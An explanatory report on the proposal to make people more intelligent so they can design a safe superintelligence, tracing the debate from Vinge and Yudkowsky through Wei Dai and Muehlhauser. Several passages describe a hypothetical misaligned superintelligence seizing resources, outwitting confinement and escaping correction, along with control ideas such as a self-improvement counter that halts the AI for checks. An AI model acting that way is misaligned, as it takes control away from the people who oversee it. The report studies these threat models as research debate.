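# Enhancing human intelligence in order to build Friendly AI

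## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence doubt that people as they are now could design a safe superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They propose to hold off building one, make some people considerably more intelligent by biological or technical means, and leave the design to them. The best-known advocates today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it the most promising of several strategies worth heavy investment, though they are unsure it would work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways of raising human intelligence, goes further in *Overview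 of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), calling it the only way forward for humanity.

### Friendly AI, alignment and enhancement

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* takes its definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who means an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. The definition does not cover what such an intellect would want. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue that intelligence and goals vary independently, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal. They add that almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources, including those that people depend on. On this view, a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would be dangerous even without malice, so its designers would have to give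 it good goals deliberately.

"Friendly AI" is an older name for a machine whose designers have managed this. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, capitalized "Friendly" to mark a technical sense, an AI whose design makes it benevolent. MIRI defines Friendly AI as an AI that has a good effect on humanity and continues to have one after improving itself far beyond the human level.

Most researchers now use the term "alignment" rather than "Friendly AI" for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, or goals that are good for people. "Alignment" is the broader term, since people also apply it to the chatbots already in use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future systems. The proposal is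 about those future systems, and some authors call aligning them "superalignment" to distinguish it from aligning current models.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, but progress in it does not bring progress in alignment research. Benson-Tilsen (2025) remarks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that does great harm than one that does great good. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that economic incentives favour fast development over safe development.

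Enhancement means raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means, for example by choosing or editing the genes of embryos, wiring brains to devices or to one another, or simulating a scanned brain on a computer. Writers also call it augmentation, intelligence amplification (IA) or human intelligence amplification (HIA). IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification* traces an earlier meaning of "intelligence amplification" to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had in mind using computers as tools for thinking, without changing the brain.

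A similar idea is that people should merge with AI to keep pace with it. MIRI's list of forecasts includes one by Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, who expected human and artificial intelligence to merge into something larger by 2048. People who merge for that reason have to keep becoming more capable as fast as the machines do. The enhanced researchers Yudkowsky and Soares propose would need only enough extra ability to work out how to build an aligned machine. They would stay recognisably human, with the same brain architecture and emotions as other people, and would not have to keep pace with AI because the race to build it would already have stopped. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that a link between brain and computer would help much with this kind of thinking, since nobody knows how to write software whose output a brain could use to solve philosophical problems.

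The other related idea is to make everyone somewhat more intelligent because that would be good in general. Both camps of advocates also like this idea. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a world with millions more gifted scientists would cure diseases and grow richer without superintelligence, and so would have less reason to gamble on building it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the book's supplement, adds that smarter people might write better treaties and policies even if they couldn't solve alignment. But the two aims call for different measures. Benson-Tilsen fully supports removing lead from the environment, which would raise the intelligence of many children, but this would hardly raise the ability of the most able people, on whom the proposal depends.

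### The argument in six premises

The advocates do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes apart into six claims.

1. If the first AI able to overpower humanity has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
2. When people of today's intelligence believe that they have solved alignment, their belief is weak evidence that they have.
3. AI systems cannot make up for this weakness, because people cannot trust or check their help well enough.
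4. More intelligent people would be more reliable.
5. Enhancement would leave their values sound.
6. There is enough time to enhance people and let them do the work, or humanity can make enough.

Premise 1 sets alignment apart from most engineering, in which people can learn from failures. Yudkowsky calls the moment it describes the "first critical try". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's general introduction to the danger, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The premise would be false if AI systems gained power so gradually that people met each kind of failure first in a system they could still switch off. It would also be false if other AI systems could restrain a bad one, or if its makers could keep it safely confined. Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubt that confinement would last long, because humans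 would have to outwit a system more intelligent than they are, and because a second, less careful team would probably be close behind the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle, but they doubt whether present-day researchers could tell a real solution from one that merely feels like a solution. They compare these researchers to the alchemists, who repeatedly persuaded themselves that they knew how to turn lead into gold. The feat is physically possible, but it takes nuclear physics, and the alchemists could not tell from their own sense of insight that they lacked this knowledge.

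Suppose, using invented numbers, that one candidate design in a hundred would work, and that researchers approve nine in ten of the good designs and one in ten of the bad. Out of a thousand designs they approve 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so an approved design works one time in twelve. To raise that to nine times in ten, they would have to approve only one in a thousand of the bad designs. Having more good ideas helps, but most of the gain in this example comes from being much harder to fool. Premise 2 would fail if researchers had a good way of catching bad designs, such as experiments on weaker systems whose results held for stronger ones, or if good designs turned out to be common. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said superalignment was beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. His opponent Geoffrey Irving,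 chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

Many alignment researchers hope to hand the problems they find too hard to an AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what defeats the best human researchers would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. They also see no way to train a system for this task alone, since nobody has a set of right answers to train it on, and no way to check its proposals. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, shares some of their pessimism but draws a different conclusion. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as AI progress accelerates. Premise 3 is false if checking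 a solution is much easier than finding one, or if a system can do useful alignment research while it is still too weak, or already too well behaved, to be a threat.

To show what greater intelligence could add, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who reached general relativity from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks could have made the theory unavoidable. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they would not. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident, which is what matters in the arithmetic above. Premise 4 would fail if, at high levels, greater intelligence did not bring better judgement and only made people better at defending a favourite theory. It would also fail if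 the obstacle to alignment is a lack of experimental feedback, which no amount of thinking could replace. Benson-Tilsen grants that very intelligent people can talk themselves into falsehoods, but expects this to become harder as they see the consequences of an error more vividly.

Premise 5 needs separate support because Muehlhauser and Bostrom's point about goals also applies to people. They observe that it is easy to find intelligent people who are immoral. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They add that the candidates should be visibly altruistic from the start, that the enhancement should be slow, and that the institution around the candidates should give them good incentives. Even then, they think it reasonable to worry about a grab for power. The premise would fail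 if large changes to a brain altered what the person cares about, or if nobody could identify the trustworthy candidates beforehand.

The remaining question is whether there is enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement cannot run alongside the AI race and is not a way to survive 2028 or 2032. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades for the work itself, so the first step Yudkowsky and Soares propose is to shut down the companies building frontier AI. Benson-Tilsen's preferred method, which changes the genome before birth, adds the years it takes a child to grow up. A child conceived in December 2026 would turn twenty in 2047. Forecasters expect powerful AI much earlier. Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nothing slows progress. Patel (2026) reports in a second interview, *AI researchers debate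 what we should do next*, that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50 percent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For methods that start with embryos, premise 6 therefore depends mostly on its second half. It would fail if governments could not stop AI development for as long as enhancement takes. A method that worked quickly on adults would shorten the pause needed, but the researchers would still need years for their work.

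Someone could accept all six premises and still oppose the proposal. The premises support the claim that enhanced researchers could succeed where others would fail, but they don't establish that enhancement would reduce the danger overall. Some enhanced people might go into capabilities research and bring the first critical try closer.

### How much more intelligent

Benson-Tilsen sets the target at many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which is more precise than "a step or two beyond Einstein." The reasoning is that AI poses philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. Going higher would add risk for no clear need, because every change to the process that makes a human being can go wrong.

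A standard deviation (SD) is a unit of spread, equal to 15 points on the IQ scale. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results within each age group, and convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve centered on 100. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and scores quickly become rare towards the top.

| IQ | SDs above the mean | People at or above this score, on a perfect bell curve | Expected number among 8 billion people |
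|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | about 1 in a trillion (more exactly, 780 billion) | 0.01 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. No test measures scores that high, and none could by ordinary methods, because test makers need people at a given level to learn what they can do. One American test for children is based on a sample of 3,480, which should include about five children at 145 or above and almost certainly none at 190. The charts in Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2024), for the current edition of the most widely used adult IQ test, stop at 160, and scores near the top of any such test have the largest errors.

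An IQ of 205 therefore indicates how rare a person's ability is, not how much ability they have, and even that assumes the bell curve keeps its shape far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Nobody knows how much better at research a person at 205 would be than one at 190, or whether the difference would be noticeable.

IQ is also only a stand-in for the ability the proposal requires, which is to solve hard, unfamiliar problems and to know when they have been solved. Benson-Tilsen calls it a very imperfect proxy, but one that is measurable and good enough to guide genetic work. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman tested Californian schoolchildren for a long study of gifted people and rejected William Shockley and Luis Alvarez because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Two cases are little evidence about IQ in general, and people with high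 scores do better on average at many kinds of intellectual work. But the proposal would select or create researchers to produce a handful of exceptional insights, and average performance is a poor guide to who will have them.

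## 1993 to 2008: Human enhancement considered and put second to Friendly AI

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described human enhancement as a second route to superhuman intelligence, alongside AI. He expected technology to create such an intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called the event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He saw four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks and their users might together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect.

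Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings, while the builders of an AI must first find out what people are and then make a machine that is all of that. Most of the projects he suggested would leave the brain as it is. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and software that made a group of people more effective than its members. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Direct links to the brain looked much harder. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

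Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he could not. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one.

In his account, amplified people would themselves be the superhuman intelligence, and their arrival would be the Singularity. He did not suggest that they should design a safe AI. He also did not think that anyone could delay AI while they got ready, because a law against it would only ensure that someone else built it first.

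### Yudkowsky's preference for AI in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky disagreed with Vinge about which approach was easier. He called self-modifying AI "the easiest path to transhumanity", meaning intelligence beyond the human level, and thought it "both likely and desirable" that AI would get there first. His discussion of power suggests why he found this desirable. He wrote that humans fear power because evolution gave them a tendency to abuse it, but he saw no reason to expect the same tendency in minds generally. If only humans are corruptible by power, he argued, a Friendly AI could race to superintelligence without the danger there would be if a human did so.

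In the book, people whose minds run on computers appear as beneficiaries of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky expected that a Friendly AI, once it had taken charge of the solar system, would offer everyone alive a choice between uploading and staying as they were.

The point about corruption is weaker than it looks, because it concerns an AI that is already Friendly and gives no reason to think that making an AI Friendly is easier than keeping an enhanced person decent. As Muehlhauser and Bostrom later argued, an AI could also be dangerous without any human lust for power.

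Enhancement also had defenders. The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk to a San Francisco conference on the Singularity, urged people to enhance themselves aggressively so that they could compete with machine minds, economically and in a conflict. He complained that believers in the Singularity rolled their eyes at this because they expected an AI to improve itself far too fast for any human to keep up. They also told him that "the code is pure" while human beings are selfish. He replied that scientists were starting to find the roots of sociopathy and violence, so perhaps they could purify the humans as well. This is an opponent's rough account of the case for building AI first, and the defence Yudkowsky had drafted a year earlier is much more careful.

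### The 2008 argument that AI would come first

That defence is a section of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He assumes that some mind will eventually exceed the present limit of human intelligence. If humanity survives the first such mind, it can use greater intelligence to deal with whatever comes later, so much depends on what that first mind is.

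Yudkowsky imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would prefer that, before anyone builds one, scientists scan individual people into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent. He asks whether this is possible before he asks whether it is desirable, because people easily grow attached to attractive options that they do not have.

His first doubt about whether this is possible concerns hardware. A faithful simulation must reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself. An AI written for computers would not have to reproduce these accidents, so AI developers would have had enough hardware for years by the time anyone could run the simulation.

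Knowledge of the brain would give them a further lead. Yudkowsky thought that scanning at this level of detail would most probably require molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and that the same technology could produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. He allowed in a footnote that improved electron microscopes might be enough for the scan. For some years before the first complete scan, researchers would have had very detailed pictures of neural circuits and would have been trying to understand them. To upgrade a scanned mind rather than just run it, they would need to know how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence.

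The hardware step has held up. It requires only that an AI can run on less computing power than a brain simulation needs, and the brain is evidence that this is possible. He also predicted the order correctly, since capable AI systems exist in 2026 and nobody has simulated a human brain. The claims about nanotechnology and neural circuits were more speculative, and AI developers turned out not to need either.

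Yudkowsky uses a comparison with aircraft to argue that improving human minds gradually would not remove the need for a theory of intelligence. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is not easy. The alternative is to start with an existing bird and change its design in steps, each of which must work, until it is as big and fast as a 747. A living bird must then be put through the same changes without being killed or hurt. Anyone who managed this would need to understand flight as well as an aircraft designer does, and also know a great deal about birds. Yudkowsky thinks that upgrading a human mind is similar, and that it would be easier to build the AI and let it upgrade the human.

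Vinge had treated the existing human brain as a head start and Yudkowsky treated it as a constraint, but they were discussing different kinds of enhancement. Vinge mostly meant better tools for an unaltered brain, which require no theory of how the brain works. Yudkowsky's bird analogy is about rebuilding the brain itself.

The comparison also reflects Yudkowsky's belief, which has not survived, that the successful builders of AI would have to understand intelligence, as aircraft designers understand aerodynamics. At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that intelligence must cease to be "any kind of mystery whatever" before people can build Friendly AI. Near the beginning, Yudkowsky compares alchemy to the early belief that an artificial neural network would be intelligent if trained by repeatedly correcting its errors. The leading AI systems now run on much larger networks trained on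 the same principle, and their makers understand only part of how they work. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, returns to the comparison with flight. One speaker in it argues that the key variables are simply a network's size and its training time.

If size and training can replace theory, AI is even easier to build than Yudkowsky supposed, which strengthens the prediction that it would come first. But its builders would also understand it less well, which makes it harder to believe that they could make it Friendly. Yudkowsky did warn that AI might be built by accumulating working methods that nobody deeply understood, and that its makers might still believe it to be friendly.

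He says that uploading is a deliberately extreme case, and that his general point is that nobody can choose the order in which technologies arrive. In support, he argues that with only part of the knowledge that uploading and upgrading require, researchers could add neurons to a living brain, connect brains usefully to computers, connect brains to one another, or build an AI. The first three are forms of enhancement. The list is a good reason to doubt that uploads would come first, but it does not show whether some lesser enhancement might arrive before AI.

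### The dangers of altering a mind

Yudkowsky argues that the lesser enhancements would not be enough. Safely raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is different from raising a Nobel Prize winner to something beyond human. Caffeine or the drug piracetam may make some people a little smarter, but will not make anyone much smarter than Einstein. Unless a method produces a sane and kind mind that is smarter than any human, he thinks the effort might be better spent finding an extremely smart person to work on Friendly AI.

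Benson-Tilsen's later target of seven standard deviations would meet this standard, but the standard is strict. A method that produced thousands of people as able as the best living scientists would fail it, yet would put far more talent on the problem than any search could find.

A method strong enough to pass the test could also cause insanity. The brain did not evolve to be modified. Its parts work within narrow limits, and even changing the balance of its neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia or other disorders. Yudkowsky expects the danger of insanity to grow as an enhanced brain moves further from the design its parts are adapted to. Someone both insane and much more intelligent than other people would be a global catastrophic risk, because they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

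He does not conclude that AI is safer in every respect. A kind person already has all the moral complexity behind what people call a friendly decision, while the designers of an AI would have to supply it. But they could also build in precautions that evolution never gave the brain. In one that Yudkowsky described in 2001, the AI would count the improvements it had made to itself since its programmers last checked it. After 50,000 improvements it would stop pursuing its own growth and call the programmers, and after 51,000 it would go into stasis until they came.

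This half of the comparison depended on an AI whose goals its programmers write down and can inspect, which did not exist then and does not exist now. Yudkowsky thought the neural networks of the time were too opaque for Friendly AI. He described a nightmare future in which researchers could use powerful, publicly available techniques to build an unfriendly AI, but would have to redo three decades of work to build a Friendly one. If current techniques have created that situation, as he and his colleagues at MIRI believe, then AI has largely lost the safety advantage he attributed to it in 2008.

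His picture of enhancement is dated too. He includes drugs, implants and scanned brains, but never mentions choosing or editing genes before birth, which is now Benson-Tilsen's preferred method. A child who inherits an unusual combination of variants that healthy people already carry may run less risk than an adult whose developed brain is rewired. But the worry about leaving the brain's natural limits applies again if the combination makes the child far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

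### Waiting for enhanced researchers

Yudkowsky writes that he considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career. He chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to produce minds beyond the human range in time to affect AI. He feared that biology would be slow to work with and that regulators would not approve experiments on people. Enhanced researchers would also need time to learn. Yudkowsky cites a rule that nobody does outstanding work without at least ten years of effort, and notes that Mozart began composing symphonies at four but took another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. An enhancement that made people learn much faster could shorten this period, but would be harder to achieve.

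He had to decide whether people who could work on Friendly AI should hold off while others worked on enhancement, in the hope that enhanced people would do better. His answer depends on how hard AI is compared with enhancement. He describes the first and last of the cases below. The middle case, in which waiting could help, is this report's addition.

| Difficulty | If Friendly AI researchers wait | If they work on it now |
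|---|---|---|
| AI is far harder than enhancement | Enhanced people arrive first and take up the problem, so the wait does no harm | They may leave some useful groundwork, but enhanced people would probably have managed without it |
| The two are about equally hard | Waiting could help, if work on Friendly AI would have hastened unsafe AI or slowed enhancement | The work could help or hurt in a close race |
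| AI is easier than enhancement | AI arrives first and nobody has prepared for it, which could be fatal | There is some chance that the first powerful AI is Friendly |

Yudkowsky concluded that not working on Friendly AI could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility", and that in a large region it would be irrelevant or harmful. He was unwilling to adopt a strategy that would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He suggested that anyone who hoped for enhanced researchers should speed up enhancement, and that they would find it difficult to persuade him to slow down.

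The size of the region does not settle the matter by itself. Let *q* be the probability of a close race and *h* the amount by which waiting would then raise the chance of a good outcome. Let *r* be the probability that AI comes clearly first, and *s* the amount by which work on Friendly AI would raise the chance of a good outcome in that case. If the choice makes no difference when AI is far harder, waiting is better only when

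*q* × *h* > *r* × *s*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 10 percent, *h* is 20 percentage points, *r* is 70 percent and *s* is 10 percentage points. Waiting then gains 2 points and loses 7, so Yudkowsky is right. But if people of ordinary intelligence have almost no hope of building Friendly AI, and *s* is only 1 point, waiting still gains 2 points and loses only 0.7. Waiting is then the better choice, even though the region in which it helps is as small as before.

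The choice therefore depends on how likely unenhanced people are to succeed in building Friendly AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it "possible for mere fallible humans to succeed". The computer engineer Wei Dai soon replied that their chances were low and that trying might hasten an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky later lowered his own estimate, and by the 2020s he favoured enhancement.

The table leaves out the option of stopping AI development until enhanced researchers were ready. Yudkowsky rejected it on political grounds. He argued that a single group with enough money can speed up a technology it likes, and he thought a hundred million dollars vastly easier to obtain than a global political change. Slowing a dangerous technology takes the cooperation of a majority, and halting it tends to require everyone's agreement, which he called impossible. The plan he and Soares now defend begins with such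 a halt. If governments could enforce one, AI would no longer arrive first, and the most dangerous case in the table would disappear. The 2008 argument is therefore a strong reason not to wait while others race ahead, but its only objection to waiting during a halt is that nobody could bring the halt about.

Yudkowsky was not very confident in his conclusion. He agreed that successful enhancement would make Friendly AI easier and help with other dangerous technologies. He did not claim to know that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and he allowed that some method might be easier and safer than AI and still powerful enough to matter, in which case, he wrote, "I may switch jobs."

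## 2009 to 2014: The case for making people smarter first

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that work on Friendly AI should not wait for enhancement. Over the next few years, several members of LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded in 2009, argued that enhancement should come first. Roko (2009), in *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, proposed raising the intelligence of the whole population to reduce existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Roko wanted more research into drugs, nutrition and magnetic brain stimulation. The only requirement was that many people would use the method.

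In an exchange with other members, Roko guessed that raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would save the world, but that raising one person's by the same amount would hardly matter. Roko saw AI as a commons problem, because everyone shares the danger but nobody gains enough from reducing it to do so alone. Roko also thought that it took a lot of intelligence even to see the danger, and that if few people saw it, work on Friendly AI would attract so little money and labour that a thousand years would not be long enough.

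Other members doubted that people failed to act because they lacked intelligence. One replied that funding depends on politics and on whether institutions work, and that clever people also adopt their institution's opinions. The same member added that giving everyone 30 extra IQ points might bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might speed up research that leads to biological weapons. Another thought that the worst risks came from moderately intelligent people with good intentions, and that enhancement would produce more of them.

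Defenders of enhancement answered with the Reversal Test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had devised. Under the test, anyone who thinks that more intelligence would be harmful should say whether less would be better. If less would not be better, they must explain why the present level is the best. The test is a good reply to general suspicion of enhancement but a weaker one to the worry about AI, because someone can believe that a more intelligent population would be better off in almost every way and still fear that it would build AI before it was ready.

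Roko also offered evidence that intelligence improves collective judgement. Countries with higher average IQ have more atheists, and a study that the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested linked education and cognitive ability to later democracy and the rule of law. Commenters objected that such comparisons mostly separate rich countries from poor ones, and that good government may produce good schools and high test scores. Even if the link is causal, it is weak evidence that a more intelligent public would notice an unfamiliar danger in time.

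### Wei Dai's threshold argument

By 2011 the idea was called "IA first". A member called Justin Shovelain had circulated an unpublished draft arguing for it. According to Wei Dai, most of the two dozen people who saw the draft agreed or nearly agreed with it. Dai had reached much the same position independently and set it out in an essay that year.

Dai assumed that humanity will eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence. The present situation, with no mind above the human level, is unlikely to last for the billions of years the universe has left. Without a Friendly superintelligence, either an unfriendly one would probably arise or civilisation would collapse. People therefore have to choose between building a Friendly AI from scratch and first improving human minds, either biologically or after copying them into computers.

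The choice depends on how hard Friendly AI is. Dai reasoned that a team below some level of ability would have practically no chance of building it. If it required at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there would be no point in attempting it directly. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and he thought it would be surprising if the same level of ability were enough to build a Friendly one.

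Building a Friendly superintelligence takes at least as much ability as building an unfriendly one, and probably more, because it has to meet an extra condition. But it doesn't follow that people today can build only the unfriendly kind. They might be able to build either. The argument depends on the further claim that humans are only barely able to build superintelligence at all, which Dai presented as an intuition.

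One reader thought people were already much more than "barely" capable of building Friendly AI. They had invented probability theory in the previous 500 years, utility theory in the last hundred, and a formal theory of causality in the last fifty. Even at one such breakthrough a century, the reader expected humanity to be more than capable enough after another five centuries. Dai replied that he was thinking of a limit of about a hundred years, because if AI took longer than that, enhancement or uploading would arrive first without any special effort, and nobody would need to choose which to pursue. The reader found the claim much more plausible with that limit.

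A related objection was that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, and that humans went from windmills to space shuttles without becoming much cleverer. Dai replied that windmills need only some mechanical intuition and trial and error, while shuttles need higher mathematics, which people below a certain IQ cannot learn. His critic thought that a less able species would still build shuttles, but more slowly, if it had scientific institutions and its civilisation did not collapse.

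Slow progress is little help if someone else is about to build an unfriendly AI. Engineers also learn much of what they know from failures, but nobody would survive a failed first critical try to learn from it. Building Friendly AI therefore requires more ability when there is less time and people can survive fewer mistakes, so Dai's argument is much stronger in a race than it would be during a long halt.

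### The risk of building the wrong AI by accident

Dai added that people who try to build a Friendly AI may build an unfriendly one instead. He thought it safe to assume that this risk follows an upside-down U as the builders' intelligence increases. Very unintelligent builders are harmless because they cannot make any superintelligence, and extremely intelligent builders would probably make a good one. The risk is greatest among people in between, who can build a superintelligence but cannot control its goals.

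Some invented numbers give the curve its shape.

| Ability of the builders | Chance that they build a superintelligence | Chance that it is Friendly if they do | Overall chance of an unfriendly one | Overall chance of a Friendly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too low | 1% | almost 0% | 1% | almost 0% |
| Just enough to build one | 50% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Somewhat higher | 90% | 20% | 72% | 18% |
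| Much higher | 90% | 90% | 9% | 81% |

If people are only just able to build a superintelligence, as Dai believed, they are on the rising side of the curve, and a modest enhancement could move them towards the peak and make an accident more likely. Only a large enhancement would take them past the peak, where the risk falls. The curve is therefore a poor argument for Roko's plan to make everyone somewhat smarter. It better supports waiting until some people are far more able than anyone today.

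The numbers are based on the assumption that people build whatever they can, but Dai expected smarter people to show more restraint because the danger would be more obvious to them. Friendly AI would also seem less difficult to them relative to unfriendly AI, so they would have less reason to neglect safety to save effort. One critic asked why the economic and political forces that push ordinary people to build unfriendly AI would not push smarter people too. Another remarked that getting enhanced people to work on reducing the risk was "itself an alignment problem", since they might speed up AI or do nothing. Benson-Tilsen returned to this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, and by 2026 Dai himself had doubts about relying on enhanced researchers.

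Dai proposed investing in producing more people at von Neumann's level, which he put at an IQ of 180 or above, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until those people were adults working on Friendly AI. He thought cloning or embryo selection could supply them, although choosing among a handful of embryos raises expected IQ by less than one standard deviation. Drugs, brain surgery and uploading were other options. He thought that if enhancement went disastrously wrong, the future would still be more likely to reflect some human values than if an AI project went wrong.

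### Dai's answer to the 2008 argument

Yudkowsky had compared the difficulty of AI with that of enhancement, and concluded that holding back from Friendly AI could help only in a small range of cases. Dai replied that this comparison needs separate estimates for Friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought it plausible that enhancement and unfriendly AI are about equally hard and that Friendly AI is much harder. In that case, people who try to build Friendly AI directly will probably not finish before unfriendly AI arrives, and they draw money and talent away from enhancement, which might otherwise have come first.

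Dai thought Friendly AI projects could also help builders who cared less about safety. An openly declared project would provoke competitors, since many people like to win, and its ideas and code would leak to less careful builders unless its secrecy was nearly perfect. Its members would also find it awkward to campaign for a delay in AI while building an AI themselves.

He suggested that Friendly AI researchers might keep to subjects that would not help anyone build an unfriendly AI. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, looked safe. Decision theory and the study of uncertainty about unproven mathematical statements looked less safe, because any capable AI might need them. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's fear that nobody would have prepared if AI came first, because some preparation could go ahead without bringing AI closer.

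One reader objected that enhancement would probably come too late, because if people were already able to build unfriendly AI, economic and political pressure would make them do it within a few decades. Dai answered that Friendly AI would probably come too late as well. It is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, so people who attempt it directly have to finish the harder task before anyone finishes the easier one. The difficulty of enhancing people does not depend on the difficulty of AI, so enhancement could be easier than both.

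Another reader suspected that it was much harder than both, and asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would have even twice the present chance of making an AI Friendly. Dai offered no evidence, but answered that if even they could not try without unacceptable risk, he expected them to realise this and look for a less direct route. This answer makes the case for enhancement depend less on enhanced people's technical skill and more on their judgement, which is harder to predict from an IQ score.

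By 2026 AI was clearly ahead of human enhancement, so the close race that Dai described did not happen. The part of his strategy that remains relevant is combining enhancement with deliberately delaying AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares now favour too.

### Muehlhauser's five considerations

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, took up Dai's question in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts that began in 2012. He turned to enhancement in September 2013. He expected the world to settle into one of four stable states within a couple of centuries: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a world government strong enough to prevent AI. He thought people could make Friendly AI more likely by working on the technical problems directly, studying strategy, improving political institutions or speeding up enhancement. He listed five considerations about enhancement, but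 said that he had sketched his thoughts on them quickly and that some of his colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of them.

The first was a version of Dai's threshold. Perhaps only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build Friendly AI, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build unfriendly AI given a few more decades, a lot of computing power, and trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against unfriendly AI.

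Muehlhauser's estimate assumed that ordinary researchers had a very long time, so it does not conflict with Dai's view that they would not succeed within a few decades. If Muehlhauser was right, a long enough halt in AI development would make enhancement unnecessary. Enhancement would still help by shortening the halt, since a government may find it easier to hold back AI for forty years than for a hundred.

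Muehlhauser thought that if ordinary researchers failed even with enough time, it would probably be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, not IQ. He was not confident that either reliably improves as IQ rises above about 140. He knew too many people with very high IQs who would welcome an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how hard data are to compress, on which random noise scores highest. As a more hopeful sign, he said that atheism becomes more common above 140. When a commenter asked where the study he had cited showed this, he conceded that it showed only that the most prestigious scientists were more atheistic than other scientists. He believed for other reasons that many of them had IQs above 140.

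Muehlhauser had better support in the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work. In experiments published in 2008, Stanovich and Richard West found that many common reasoning errors had almost no correlation with cognitive ability. One of these was myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own opinion. More able people did better at some other tasks, such as noticing that an argument with a believable conclusion was invalid. Roko had cited the same experiments in 2009 as evidence that intelligence protects people from bias, but admitted that the protection was far from complete.

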